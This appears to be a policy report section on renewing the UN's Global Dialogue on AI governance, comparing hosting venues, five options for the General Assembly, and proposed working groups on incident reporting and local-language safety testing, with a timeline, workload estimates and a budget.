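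The third venue is the network of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, founded it in November 2024. In December 2025 they dropped the word "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have tested the same models in several languages to find out why their results differed.

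Some institutes also have access that the UN lacks. The American institute has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Tanner and colleagues. But the network does not include China, and most developing countries have no institute that could join.

None of these venues includes both the United States and China, so moving the whole Dialogue to one of them would force many countries to choose a side or leave them without a seat. Camelli and de Mooij mention a similar problem in taxation, where talks on a UN convention run alongside an OECD process and governments worry about duplication.

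Moving individual tasks makes more sense. One participant in the July discussion compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's. A UN group could use the OECD's incident categories as its first draft and ask the safety institutes to help design its tests. The UN would bring in the countries that the other venues leave out.

### Five options for the Assembly

Paragraph 6 of resolution 79/325 is a model for a short renewal, since a new resolution would only need to name the next host events. The wording below is illustrative:

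| Option | Text the Assembly would need | Meeting days a year | Who could block it | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the Dialogue lapse | None, though a tidy ending needs: "The Panel will present its annual report to the General Assembly." | 0 | A majority that votes to renew the Dialogue | Most countries lose their only regular forum on AI, and the Panel loses its main audience |
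| Renew it unchanged | "The Dialogue will meet in Geneva in 2028 and in New York in 2029, on its present terms." | 2 | A majority; a single state can only force a vote | Each summary repeats the last, and nobody uses it |
| Add two time-limited working groups | The same sentence, plus: "Two working groups will carry out the tasks in the annex. One will end in January 2029 and the other in January 2030." | 6, plus short online sessions | A majority could refuse to create them; any member could later block a text that requires consensus | Too few governments send experts or money |
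| Make it permanent, with a five-year review | "The Dialogue will continue without an end date. In 2032 the Assembly will review it and may change or close it by a vote." | About 10 on the cyber model | A majority at the start; under a consensus rule, any state could later block changes | Arguments over procedure use up the first years |
| Move the work elsewhere | "The Assembly invites [a named body] to take on [a named task] and to report by 2029." | None for the Dialogue; the new host decides its own | Members of the receiving body | The new host excludes a leading AI power or most developing countries |

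These voting rules apply only if the Assembly acts within existing resources, because under the UN Charter budgetary questions need a two-thirds majority of the states voting. Diplomats will also try hard to reach consensus before calling a vote, so one determined government can still weaken or delay the text.

Letting the Dialogue lapse would save governments two days of meetings. It would make sense if they no longer wanted a forum that includes everyone, but the enthusiasm in Bridgetown suggests they still do. If the co-chairs cannot get agreement on common understandings in 2027, that would be weak evidence that the experiment has failed, though critics will say it has. Two of the UN's expert groups on cyber security also ended without a report.

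Renewing the Dialogue unchanged would be the easiest option to agree on, but for the same reason the least likely to produce results. It would work best as a fallback. Two more meetings would at least give reviewers a total of four to assess.

A permanent Dialogue would spare governments another argument over renewal. The Assembly could make the present two-day format permanent, so the Dialogue would not need ten meeting days a year. But states spent four years agreeing on the design of the cyber Mechanism, and they have not begun to design a permanent body for AI. If they hurry to finish by the end of 2027, they may be stuck with bad rules. The sentence in the table that allows a vote in 2032 would reduce that danger, though governments that value consensus will probably try to remove it.

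Working groups would test whether governments can produce something together before they decide on a permanent body. A group that failed would still end on a known date and would have cost little. The two groups below would also cover the parts of Guterres's framework on common testing, transparency and support for countries with little capacity. They would not provide independent oversight, which would need a separate negotiation that the United States would almost certainly oppose.

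### Two working groups, from May 2027 to February 2029

One group would draft the incident-reporting form proposed earlier. It needs two years because it has to run two trials.

The other would produce a kit for testing AI systems in local languages within one year. The Panel argued for such tests in a thematic brief on capacity-building, published on 22 November 2026. According to allAfrica's summary of the brief, models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A kit would appeal to governments that put capacity first and to the groups that put safety first.

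Native speakers could write 200 questions on subjects such as medicines, emergencies and scams, because translated questions often miss how people ask for help. Testers would put the questions to a model in the local language and in English translation. Two people would then mark each answer as safe or unsafe without knowing which model wrote it. At three minutes an answer, marking one language would take about 20 hours, which even a small regulator could manage.

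Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 4 of the 200 questions (2 per cent) in English and 16 (8 per cent) in the local language. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If the counts were 4 and 8 instead, chance could easily explain the difference, and testers would need more questions. They should also keep half of the questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them.

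The kit can be used without permission from Washington or Beijing, because it tests models that the public can already use. The incident group, however, would depend on companies and regulators to share what they know.

The dates of the Dialogue in May 2027, the Compact review that September and the end of the Panel members' terms are already fixed, but the other dates in this calendar are assumptions.

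| Date | Step | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 May 2027 | The co-chairs put both tasks to governments in New York | A list of governments willing to send experts |
| June–August 2027 | The co-chairs finish their consultations | Common understandings that name incident reporting and testing in local languages as priorities |
| September 2027 | Governments review the Compact | Political agreement to renew the Dialogue |
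| By mid-December 2027 | The Assembly adopts a resolution | Two mandates, and dates for the Dialogue in 2028 and 2029 |
| January–February 2028 | Governments appoint experts, donors make pledges and the groups begin online | Elected chairs and a work plan for each group |
| July 2028 | The groups meet in Geneva, next to the third Dialogue | A draft form and a draft kit, for governments to comment on |
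| September–November 2028 | Members try out the form on past incidents and the kit in six languages | Published results, including disagreements |
| September 2028–January 2029 | The UN recruits the next Panel members, and the Assembly votes on them | A new Panel, ready to start without a gap |
| January 2029 | The language group finishes and closes | A final kit, sent to the Assembly |
| 11 February 2029 | The current Panel members' terms end | The incident group continues for another year, with its second trial to come |

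The schedule is tightest in the autumn of 2027, because the July 2028 drafts will be late or poor if the Assembly has not adopted a resolution by December. To guard against this, a few willing governments could start the language kit themselves and offer it to the Assembly later, as countries did with joint pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits.

### The load on a small delegation

Six meeting days a year sounds light, but meetings are the smaller part of the work. Suppose each group holds eight two-hour sessions online and sends out two drafts for comment in 2028:

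| Working days for one official | Dialogue | Each working group |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings in person | 2 | 2 |
| Travel | 2 | 0 (same trip) |
| Online sessions | 0 | 2 |
| Reading and preparation | 2 | 4 |
| Comments on drafts | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **6** | **12** |

A country that joined both groups would need 30 working days of an official's time a year, or about one in seven. It would need 18 days if it joined one group and 6 if it joined neither. The in-person meetings would have to be held one after another so that one person could attend them all, which would make the trip to Geneva just over a week long.

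Thirty days is too much for a mission where one diplomat covers AI and several other subjects. Most of the work suits a regulator or university researcher better, and neighbouring countries could share it. The members of CARICOM, for example, could send one expert to each group, and both experts could report back to all the members. Each government would still see the drafts and keep its own vote in the Assembly.

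The two groups would need a modest budget of about $1.1 million. At the rates assumed earlier for the Panel, four staff would cost $800,000 a year, and travel for 60 experts from poorer countries would add $300,000. If donors will not pledge that much, the Assembly should create only the language group, which would cost about half as much and finish first.

By February 2029, governments would have one finished product and one partly tested draft. They could count the countries that had used the kit and check whether any developer had fixed a fault found with it. If fewer than ten countries had used it, this group's results would give governments little reason to create more groups or make the Dialogue permanent.
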